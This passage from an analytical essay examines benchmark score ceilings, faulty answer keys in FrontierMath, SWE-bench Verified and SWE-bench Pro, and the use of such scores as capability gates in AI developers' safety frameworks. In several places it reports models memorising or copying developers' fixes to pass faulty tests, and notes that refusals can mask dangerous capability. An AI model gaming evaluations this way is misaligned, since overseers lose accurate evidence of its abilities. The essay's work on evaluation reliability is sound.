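The same matching program counts the names for both the ceiling and the score. Suppose a question has four expected names, the added text contains three of them and the model's answer contains two. The ceiling is 0.75, the score is 0.5 and the difference is −0.25. Averaged over all the questions, the copy ceiling was 0.964, and every model scored between 0.022 and 0.067 below it. Copying the text would therefore have beaten all ten models on this measure, although the pasted text would be a poor answer.

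O'Hare calls the copy ceiling a reference point and not an upper bound, because a model can supply a correct name that the text doesn't contain. This happened in only three of 11,360 cases in his test. A score near the ceiling also doesn't mean that the model merely copied. If the text states that Project A uses Module B and that Module B requires Component C, a model may have to infer that Project A needs Component C. This answer gets the same score as a copy because the name is already in the text.

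The ceiling changes with the questions. When O'Hare had a model reword them to avoid the words his lookup program relies on, the average copy ceiling on the 506 usable questions fell from 0.964 to 0.328. If a model scored 0.32 on the reworded questions, comparing that score with the old ceiling would suggest that the model ignored most of the information in its prompt. Comparing it with the new ceiling would show that the model used nearly all of that information and that the lookup program caused the low score.

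The ceiling also changes with the matching program. O'Hare repeated the scoring with a program that accepts paraphrases, at three levels of strictness, and the average ceiling ranged from 0.937 to 0.980. But he recalculated the models' scores the same way, and all ten models stayed below the ceiling at every level. If he had compared their new scores with the old ceiling, part of the difference would have come from the change of program.

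O'Hare also ran a simple check that would work for many other ceilings. He ran the scoring code on the text the models had seen, as if that text were an answer, and confirmed that the result equalled the reported ceiling on all 510 questions. The main weakness is that he evaluated his own system with questions drawn from its own knowledge base, so the figures may not hold for other systems. The method doesn't depend on those figures, and calculating the ceiling needs no extra model runs.

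A ceiling for each item can follow the test when its contents change. For any subset *S*, the ceiling is the average over the items in it:

$$C_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

Human baselines could work the same way if researchers published people's results on every item. A maintainer who removed 50 faulty questions could then recalculate the human score on the rest without recruiting anyone. This would fail for a set like Diamond, because the experts' answers determined which questions stayed in, so their average would be 100%. A set like that needs a new baseline from people whose answers didn't influence the selection.

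## Audits that correct a test set and move its ceiling

Removing 50 faulty questions would be a small correction compared with recent ones. In 2026, Epoch AI fixed or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, were broken. When this many items are faulty, a low score may reflect the test's errors more than the system's ability, and correcting those errors can raise a score by more than a new model does.

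### How faulty items limit a score

If a share *e* of a test's items rejects every correct answer, the label-error ceiling described earlier is 1 − *e*, so a test with a fifth of its items faulty has a ceiling of 80%. This bound is a special case of a more general formula:

$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,s + e f$$

Here *s* is the share of sound items the system passes, and *f* is the share of faulty items it passes. The bound assumes *s* is 1 and *f* is 0.

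In practice *f* can be higher. A programming task may require a function name that isn't in the instructions, and a correct program will pass if it happens to use that name. If a quarter of correct programs do, a system that is always right would score 85% on average on the test above. A system can also pass a faulty item by giving the key's wrong answer, either through leakage or by making the same mistake as the key's author.

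Faulty items that accept wrong answers don't lower the ceiling, but they let weak systems score higher than they should. An audit that reports both kinds of fault as one percentage makes the ceiling look lower than it is.

The share *e* also has to be a share of all scored items. Auditors often start with the items that look most suspicious, which have a higher fault rate than the test as a whole.

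### How Epoch AI found the errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to early research level, and Tier 4 is research-level. A program checks each answer. The answers are usually large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid but promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. The human review was a sensible precaution because an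 AI reviewer may flag a correct answer key if AI models tend to make the same mistake on that problem.

The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists how many problems it corrected and removed, from which the other rows follow:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
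| Share corrected or removed | 42.7% | 38.0% | 42.0% |
| Ceiling on the original set if *f* = 0 | 57.3% | 62.0% | 58.0% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Sampling chance can't plausibly explain the gap between one in 20 and 42%. If 42% of the problems had errors, a random sample of 50 would almost never contain only two or three flawed problems. The second reviewers must have missed most of the errors, unless they used a narrower definition of an error. Errors are easy to miss when a problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, so a low error rate from a human spot check is weak evidence that a very hard test is sound.

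For example, the statement of one public problem contained a mistake. Several models correctly solved the problem as written but got no credit, because the answer key was for the problem the author had meant to ask.

### A limit that looked like the models' own

Eight months before the correction, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) tried to estimate how many problems in Tiers 1 to 3 current models could solve at all. GPT-5 solved 29% of the 290 private problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs raised the share solved by less than the previous doubling. The researchers then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none. Across all models and runs, 165 problems, or 57%, had been solved.

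Epoch AI extrapolated that repeated runs would solve at most 70% of the problems. Allowing for errors in up to 10% of the problems, it concluded that the models of the time probably could not solve the remaining 20%.

Models had never solved 125 of the private problems, and the audit found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers. The two groups can't be identical, since some problems with errors may still have been solvable and some sound problems were surely too hard. But even repeated failures on a faulty problem don't show what a model can do.

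The same post mentions a projection that scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported a best score of 52.4% on Tiers 1 to 3, from GPT-5.5 Pro. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected problems, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The projection came true on the corrected test but would probably have failed on the original, whose ceiling may have been about 57%.

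### Models scored on both versions of Tier 4

Epoch AI reports that rankings on version 2 are similar to the old ones but that scores are higher across the board. Four systems have published Tier 4 scores on both versions:

| System | Original Tier 4 | Corrected Tier 4 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 12.5% | 19.5% | +7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 72.5% | +37.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% | 78.0% | +38.4 |
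| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 75.6% | +27.6 |

The original GPT-5 Pro score is from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which reports that the model solved six of 48 private problems. The model's corrected score is from LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which copies it from Epoch AI's data. The original GPT-5.5 scores are OpenAI's. The remaining figures are from *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied that takes its corrected scores from a secondary leaderboard. These figures are less reliable, although The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives a similar figure of about 75% for GPT-5.5.

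The co-mathematician scored higher than GPT-5.5 Pro on the original problems but lower on the corrected ones. However, it ran on the original test without the computing limits that applied to the other systems, and its new score is well within the margin of error of GPT-5.5 Pro's.

Stronger models gained more from the correction. A model benefits from a corrected problem only if it can solve that problem, so GPT-5 Pro had little to gain. GPT-5.5 led GPT-5 Pro by 23 points on the original problems and by 53 on the corrected ones, so the errors had hidden much of the difference between strong and weak models.

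Digital Applied attributes most of GPT-5.5's gain to the correction, but so few problems were corrected that it is hard to attribute the whole gain to it. The original score corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems, and the new score to 29 or 30 of the remaining 41. Only 12 problems in Tier 4 had been corrected. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before the correction and solved them all afterward, its total would have risen from 17 to 29.

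It's more realistic to assume that GPT-5.5 solves corrected problems about as often as unchanged ones. If all 17 of its original successes were on the 29 or so unchanged problems, its success rate there was 59%. At that rate it would solve about seven of the 12 corrected problems and score about 59% on version 2. The other 13 or 14 points could come from different settings in the two runs or from chance, since the new score has a margin of about seven points either way.

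### Progress and correction in the rise from 5% to 97.6%

The best models scored about 5% on Tier 4 in July 2025. AI World lists the leader, o4-mini, at 6.3%, or three of the 48 private problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on version 2, or 40 of 41 problems. That is about 91 points higher, but the two scores come from different versions of the test.

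A model with scores on both versions can link the two, as anchor systems do when a benchmark changes. With GPT-5.5 as the link, the rise breaks down like this:

$$\underbrace{(35.4-6.3)}_{\text{progress, original set}} + \underbrace{(72.5-35.4)}_{\text{change of version}} + \underbrace{(97.6-72.5)}_{\text{progress, corrected set}} = 29.1+37.1+25.1$$

The change of version accounts for about 40% of the total rise. With GPT-5 Pro as the link, the three parts of the rise are 6.2, 7.0 and 78.1 points, and the change of version accounts for only 8%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the correction raises a stronger model's score more, so its apparent share of the rise depends on which model is the link.

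The best way to measure progress is to score both the earlier and later models on the corrected problems. Nobody seems to have published an o4-mini score on version 2, but if it would score no higher than GPT-5 Pro's 19.5%, the gain was at least 78 points. On the original problems, even a perfect solver might have scored only about 60%, so the same progress would have appeared as a gain of about 54 points.

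The "progress" parts also include other changes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025, because models kept running out of tokens. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, also has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems. This access can't explain the whole rise, since Anthropic's Fable 5 scores 87.8% on version 2.

The correction distorts comparisons most over short periods. On the corrected problems, Fable 5 scored 87.8% in June 2026, about ten points above GPT-5.5 Pro's 78.0%. GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 39.6% on the original set in April, so comparing across versions gives a gain of 48 points in two months, 38 of which come from the change of version. For comparison, the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 had added about eight points on the original set.

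### SWE-bench Verified and the 84% ceiling

In programming benchmarks, the answer key is a set of automatic tests. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report from an open-source Python project and the code from before the developers fixed the bug. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests, and the fix must pass all of them. The developers wrote some of these tests to check their own fix, so those tests may require details that the bug report doesn't mention.

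OpenAI had already tried to remove such problems. In 2024, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500 for the Verified set. In the six months leading up to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible for the slow progress.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, which is 82:

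- 49 problems had tests that were too narrow and rejected valid solutions. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix fails if it calls the function anything else.
- 26 had tests that were too wide and checked for work that the description didn't request. In one case, the developers had fixed three bugs at once and the description covered only one of them.
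- Seven had other faults.

A reader might subtract 59.4% from 100% and conclude that no honest model can score above 41%. That is the ceiling for the 138 audited problems only. For the full set, the calculation is

$$1-\frac{82}{500} = 1-0.164 = 83.6\%$$

With a ceiling of about 84%, the best model had less than three points of headroom rather than 19. The slowdown in scores was therefore poor evidence of a slowdown in ability.

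The true ceiling could be lower, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. Their tests accept at least some solutions, since o3 solved those problems consistently, but they may reject others that are just as good. The ceiling could also be higher, because OpenAI describes the 82 faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible, and the tests for some of them may accept a few correct solutions.

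Auditing only the problems that a model fails is also one-sided, because it can find tests that reject good solutions but will miss tests that accept bad ones. If a maintainer fixed only the faults found this way, scores could rise but would be very unlikely to fall.

### Scores above the ceiling

AI Updates' *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) lists a SWE-bench Verified score of 95% for Claude Fable 5, citing another website. If that figure is right and covers all 500 problems, the model failed only 25. Even if all 25 were among the 82 faulty problems, the model would still have passed at least 57 faulty ones.

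A model could do this by guessing well. Projects have naming habits, and a model that has read a project's code might choose the same function name as its developers. It could also reproduce the developers' fix from its training data, because the projects and their histories are public and companies often train on them.

OpenAI first found evidence of memorization in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the project the task came from, had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1. If all 31 tasks are among the 82 flawed ones, a model that solved them and every sound task would score 89.8%.

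OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, with up to 15 turns to try different prompts. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced parts of some fixes or problem statements. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI didn't test Fable 5, so its 95% score doesn't prove that it memorised anything.

Evaluators could learn more by reporting scores on the 82 faulty problems and the other 418 separately. A high score on the faulty ones would mean that the model knows or can guess what the developers did. That may be useful to somebody working on the same project, but a gate on the total score would wrongly count it as the ability to fix a bug from its description. A high score on the other 418 would be better evidence of programming skill, though a model may have memorised some of those fixes too.

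### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In July, it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

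An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents examined each task and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. They found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). In the second, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group studied the remaining 445 tasks closely, so both counts could be too low.

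A ceiling of 70% would be too low, though, because some of these faults make the test easier. The engineers identified weak tests, which can pass an incomplete fix, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Leaving those tasks out of the faulty count gives a ceiling of about 75% using the engineers' figures and 77% using the agents'. Both estimates are rough because a task can have several faults, but the best score, 80.3%, is above both.

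Another audit, reported in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, covered the whole set and estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable, which implies a ceiling between 76% and 85%. The top score could be legitimate if the ceiling is near 85%, but if it is near 76%, some of that score must come from guesswork, memory or cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

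### Correcting the key or keeping the series

Correcting faulty items makes a test a better measure of ability, but the new scores can no longer be compared with earlier ones. A maintainer who wants to keep scores comparable has to leave the errors in place.

Suppose a developer had promised extra security for any model that scores 50% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. None of the four systems with scores on both versions reaches 50% on the original problems, but GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Pro and the co-mathematician all score well above it on the corrected ones. If the developer had instead required a 50% score before a system could be used, the correction would have allowed the use of all three.

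Keeping the original problems would avoid this sudden change, but their ceiling is about 60%, so no system could reach a danger threshold of 70% by solving them correctly. If 70% were instead the score required for approval, every system that solved the problems correctly would fail, while one that had memorised the faulty answers might pass.

Whether the threshold should change with the test depends on why the owner chose it. If 50% was meant to represent solving half of the research problems, it should stay at 50% on the corrected set, where it finally has that meaning. If the owner chose 35% to flag any model stronger than GPT-5.5, which scored 35% on the original set, the equivalent threshold on the corrected set is about 73%. An owner who never wrote down the reason can't tell which applies.

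The forecasting site Manifold has a question, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, about the best score by the end of 2026. At one point, forecasters gave a score of 90% or more only a 4% chance. Under its rules, the question will switch to an updated version of the benchmark if one appears "with comparable difficulty". The corrected problems may be about as hard for a mathematician as the originals, but models' scores on them are up to twice as high, so people could disagree about whether the rule applies. Anyone who writes a similar rule for a gate has to say whether "difficulty" refers to the mathematics or to the scores.

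Some corrections are easier to apply to past results than others. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade the saved answers without running any model. The other was in the problem statement, which made the saved answers useless because the models had answered a different question. Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10%, but not to weaker ones. After the June correction, it reran a selection of older models on version 2, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

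Maintainers could also keep reporting scores on the items that the audit left unchanged. FrontierMath has 203 of these, and anyone with per-problem results could calculate old and new models' scores on them without further runs. These scores would be comparable and free of the known errors. But only about 30 of the unchanged private problems are in Tier 4, so a score near 60% would have a standard error of nine points. The unchanged problems may also be easier than the rest, since mathematicians probably make fewer mistakes in simpler problems, so a gate on this subset would need its own threshold.

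## Gates in safety frameworks and model reports

A wrong ceiling does the most damage when a company uses the score to decide how carefully it must handle a dangerous model. Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which describe the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. Developers often publish the results of their safety tests in a model report, or system card, released alongside a new model.

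Many of these tests can serve as gates that rule out a capability when a model scores below human experts. This works only if the model and the experts took the same test, which is often hard to check from the reports.

### One virology test in three model reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report includes a version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory problems. For the o3 and Gemini reports, the model answered an early set of questions by choosing one answer to each. SecureBio, which makes the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer.

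SecureBio later ran o3 and its predecessor o1 in the harder format:

| Answer format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one answer | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all correct answers | 35% | 44% |

In the easier format, o3 looks no more capable than o1. A developer with a danger threshold of 50% would have stopped both models based on the easier format and cleared both based on the harder one. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated, even though 59% is far from a perfect score. The early question set was slightly different, so the format may not explain the whole change.

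A harder format can also magnify small differences. Suppose each question lists five statements and the model must judge all five correctly. A model that is right about 85% of individual statements would score about 44%, and one that is right about 81% would score about 35%, so a four-point gap on individual statements becomes a nine-point gap on the test.

The o3 and Claude Opus 4 reports gave a human score for VCT, but the Gemini report didn't. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's chart to show how much they help a reader. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. For VCT, however, they compared the experts' score on the harder format with Gemini's score on the easier one. They disclose this in the caption, but the chart makes the model look better against experts than a matched test would. A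 ruling-out gate set at that expert score would tend to raise false alarms.

OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA could produce the opposite error. FutureHouse wrote ProtocolQA as a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, and OpenAI removed the answer options to make it harder and more realistic. Reed and colleagues praise the o3 report for explaining the change clearly. But if the original questions had four options each, experts who knew 73.3% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 80%. Without the options, they would score about 73%. A model that scored 77% on the open-ended version would be better than those experts, yet a gate set at their multiple-choice score of 80% would clear it. Experts therefore have to take the open-ended version too.

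Some tests are too small or too secret for a reader to judge the threshold. The Claude Opus 4 report includes a private set of 33 questions called "Bioweapons knowledge questions" but gives no example, so a reader can't tell whether it tests recall or planning. Each question is worth about three percentage points, so luck can change the result. If the danger threshold were 80%, a model with a long-run average of 85% would score below it about 22% of the time.

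### What STREAM asks developers to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* would expose most of these mismatches. Its 28 criteria cover only reporting quality, so a developer can satisfy them with a badly designed test, as long as the report gives readers enough information to notice the flaws.

A developer gets full credit for a gate only if it reports the score ranges that would show a capability to be present or absent, why it chose them, and whether it chose them before or after the test. A threshold can work well for ruling out a dangerous capability but badly for confirming it. In one hypothetical example, undergraduates score 60% on an easy multiple-choice test, so a lower score is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skills, but a score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that it has them.

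If the model answered only some of the questions, the developer must also say how many are in the full test and how it chose the subset. It must justify any change to the test-maker's recommended format. Readers of the o3 report would have learned from this that its VCT result came from an easier version of the test, although SecureBio published its recommendation only after that report.

For a human baseline, developers should also report how they recruited and motivated the experts, and the uncertainty in the experts' score. Poorly motivated experts would make the model look more dangerous than it is. Developers should also say whether each expert answered the whole test or only questions in their own field. In another invented example, "expert level" could mean 62%, the experts' overall average, or 71.2%, the average of the microbiologists among them on questions about their specialism.

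All of this has to appear in the model report itself. A baseline given only in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count, because a reader who has to look it up may not notice that it came from another version of the test set. Developers can leave out dangerous details if an independent party sees them and vouches for them.

A gate also has to specify which of a model's scores counts. STREAM's fictional model averages 47.3%, well below the fictional experts' 62%, but scores 68.8% in its best run. With extra supporting software, more time and the best of five answers, its average rises to 63.7%, also above the experts' score. The best run may deserve more weight in a test for dangerous capabilities, since one harmful answer could be enough.

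Safeguards can distort a score too. A model that refuses to answer biology questions will score badly on them, but someone who gets round the refusals may find it very capable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two products built on the same model, with stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable. A ruling-out gate that tested only Fable could clear the model even if testing Mythos would show it to be dangerous. Safeguards don't always lower scores, however, as OpenAI's o1 scored higher with them than without them on two chemical and biological tests.

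Reed and colleagues compared the three model reports with STREAM in October 2025. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least partly. Results for individual tests were worse. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 for another biology test. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

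Much of the missing information would have been easy to add, such as the number of questions or an expert score from a published paper. But no report included an example question, a full account of how the developer tried to get the model's best performance, or the results that would have changed the report's conclusion. The last omission matters most for a gate. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't explain what combination of results would have raised its risk assessment.

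These companies were among the most open at the time, and all three reports came out before STREAM. Reed and colleagues say reporting seems to have become more detailed over the years, so their counts may not describe reports from 2026.

### When a ruling-out gate can no longer clear a model

Suppose a developer treats any model that scores below 60% on a laboratory test as harmless. The rule works while most harmless models score below 60% and most dangerous ones score above it. Once 95% of both kinds score above 60%, the developer can't use a score above that mark to tell which kind a new model is. The test has then saturated as a gate, even if models could still improve from 60% to 90%.

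The same can happen to a measurement without a fixed maximum. In May 2026, METR added its warning about time horizons above 16 hours, together with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If a developer had promised extra security for models with a time horizon of 40 hours, an estimate of 20 hours would seem well below the threshold, but it would be weak evidence that the true figure was below 40. A gate at eight hours would still flag models that exceed it, but it couldn't show that the newest models don't need extra security.

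A developer that relies on METR's published figures may also have no figure to use. METR doesn't promise to test every important model, and its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

Replacing the test is the most direct solution. For example, the harder VCT format separated o3 from o1 again. But a new test needs a new human baseline, and the developer has to decide whether its old promise still applies.

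Moving the threshold takes less work. If models have passed an expert score of 60%, the developer could raise the gate to 80%, but 80% would no longer represent expert performance. Label errors might also make the new threshold unreachable. On the hard SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI audited, for example, a danger threshold of 50% would be above the label-error ceiling of about 41%.

Developers can also compare a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Such comparisons are convenient because both models can take the same tests, even flawed ones. However, *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a series of these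 comparisons can hide how capable the models have become. If each new model may score three points more than the last without a new assessment, the tenth could score 30 points more than the model originally assessed.

Finally, a developer can rely on judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) uses two levels for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic places the model at CB-1. The card's summary bases this on the model's weaknesses and its inability to replace scarce human expertise, and gives no score that would have put it at CB-2. For cyber risk, the summary reports no sign that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities, but again gives no threshold.

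In his post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the same pattern in the report for Claude Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, people used the model to write research plans. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model was below CB-2, but asks what number would have put it above.

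Cybersecurity tests have similar problems. Mowshowitz considers ExploitBench essentially saturated. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym (39%), and he notes that some of the remaining 528 can't be solved. If only 500 of the 869 were solvable, the model would already have solved 68% of those.

### A gate at twice the normal speed of progress

The summary of the Opus 5.5 system card gives one numerical threshold for Anthropic's safety framework decisions, which is a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development caused by AI. This threshold isn't a score on a named test. In September, Anthropic reported that its internal measures didn't show such a doubling.

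One way to estimate the pace is to use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The calculation is then roughly

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{index points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{index points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025}}$$

The baseline is the company's own past progress instead of the score of human experts. METR spent from 12 August to 29 October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and several estimates are now public:

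| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration | 95% confidence interval | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | not given | Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) |
| METR's estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 | Infobae |
| System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | 1.88 | 1.62 to 2.28 | Mowshowitz |

According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes new models that Anthropic hadn't released. A small difference in the newest model's score can matter. Suppose the index used to rise by 14 points a year. If the best released model is 23.8 points above the best model of a year earlier, the acceleration is 1.7. If an unreleased model is 26.6 points above that earlier model, the acceleration is 1.9, and another 1.4 points would bring it to the gate. The real calculation fits a trend to many models,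 but the latest ones still influence it a lot.

Whether progress counts as a sustained doubling also depends on the shape of the trend. Anthropic had earlier described its progress as a one-time jump, which is not a lasting acceleration if the old pace then resumes. By the time of the Mythos 5.2 report, a change of slope fitted the data better. Two reasonable descriptions of nearly the same scores could therefore lead to opposite conclusions.

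The public estimates are all below 2, but the confidence intervals for METR and Mythos 5.2 both include 2. Mowshowitz points out that 32 of 100 repeated fits for Mythos 5.2 gave an acceleration of at least 2, and argues that Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out a doubling. He is right if Anthropic has to show that its pace is below the threshold, but if it only has to compare its best estimate with the threshold, 1.88 passes.

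It also does not settle how much of the acceleration counts. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers that share very uncertain. At an acceleration of 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over the old pace, giving an AI-caused acceleration of 1.72. Total acceleration would have to reach 2.25 before AI alone doubled the pace. That is close to the upper limit of METR's interval for Mythos 5.2, so well under 32 of the 100 fits would reach it. Mowshowitz's argument is therefore weaker if the threshold covers only AI-caused acceleration, but the interval still extends beyond 2.25.

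Anthropic's decision didn't depend on any estimate reaching 2. Its policy applies when the company observes or expects the specified acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic updated the filing for its planned stock market listing the day after it released Mythos 5.2. The filing states that the company has met the threshold because of what it expects from future models, not what it has observed from current ones.

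### Fixed numbers and overall judgement

Supporters of numerical gates argue that outsiders can check them and that developers can't easily change them after a disappointing result. Koyejo adds that regulators especially need comparable evidence before release because, unlike product teams, they can't try out a system and then change their minds.

The dispute over Anthropic's pace supports part of this argument. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the company might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Readers could point to a contradiction between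 "not yet" and "plausibly" only because the report used a specific number.

METR could then disagree with Anthropic on a precise point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' research, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

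But outsiders can check a number only if they can see the measurements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate. Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy. For now, the public must rely on METR and Anthropic for measurements against the fixed threshold.

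The threshold of 2 also stayed fixed while people argued about which models to include, how to fit the trend and how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI. Because the test was not fixed too, people could no longer use their discretion in setting the threshold but could still use it in measuring the result.

People who favour judgement argue that a model can cross a threshold, or stay below it, for reasons that have little to do with risk. There is good evidence for this too. METR warns that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate real progress, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the earlier pace had been 25% faster, the same current pace would give an acceleration of about 1.5 instead of 1.9. But more automation of research could speed up progress further, in which case 1.9 would understate future acceleration.

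METR questioned whether the July models were below the threshold, but in the same review it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. An early warning threshold is supposed to trigger before the risk becomes high, so crossing it at low risk may mean that it worked. A supporter of judgement could instead cite this as a case where the number did not match the risk.

In these documents, conclusions based on judgement are hard to check. A reader can't tell what evidence would have led Anthropic to conclude that a model had reached CB-2. Each new model can be slightly more capable than the last, and there is no stated point at which the improvements add up to a new category. Anthropic may well be right that its models remain below CB-2, and Mowshowitz agrees with that conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

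As a compromise, Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance which results would indicate a substantially higher risk, but remain free to interpret those results in light of other evidence. OpenAI already uses what it calls indicative thresholds internally. The sample text in *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an example of such a rule, in which a fictional developer raises the risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. The conditions include scores above the expert average on two or more benchmarks and a majority of an expert panel asking for stronger safeguards.

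A rule like this is less sensitive to flaws in any one test. Suppose each condition wrongly holds for a harmless model 20% of the time. The false alarm rate would be 67% if any one condition were enough to raise the risk level, but about 6% if three were required. If each condition correctly holds for a dangerous model 80% of the time, the rule catches 94% of dangerous models. These figures assume that the conditions fail independently, which is optimistic. A weak harness could lower every benchmark score at once, and those scores might reassure the experts who see them.

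The developer could still depart from its rule after seeing the results, for example because an audit had found faulty answer keys. Under STREAM, the developer would have to acknowledge the change so readers could judge whether the reason was convincing.

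## Rules for versioning, refreshing and retiring test suites

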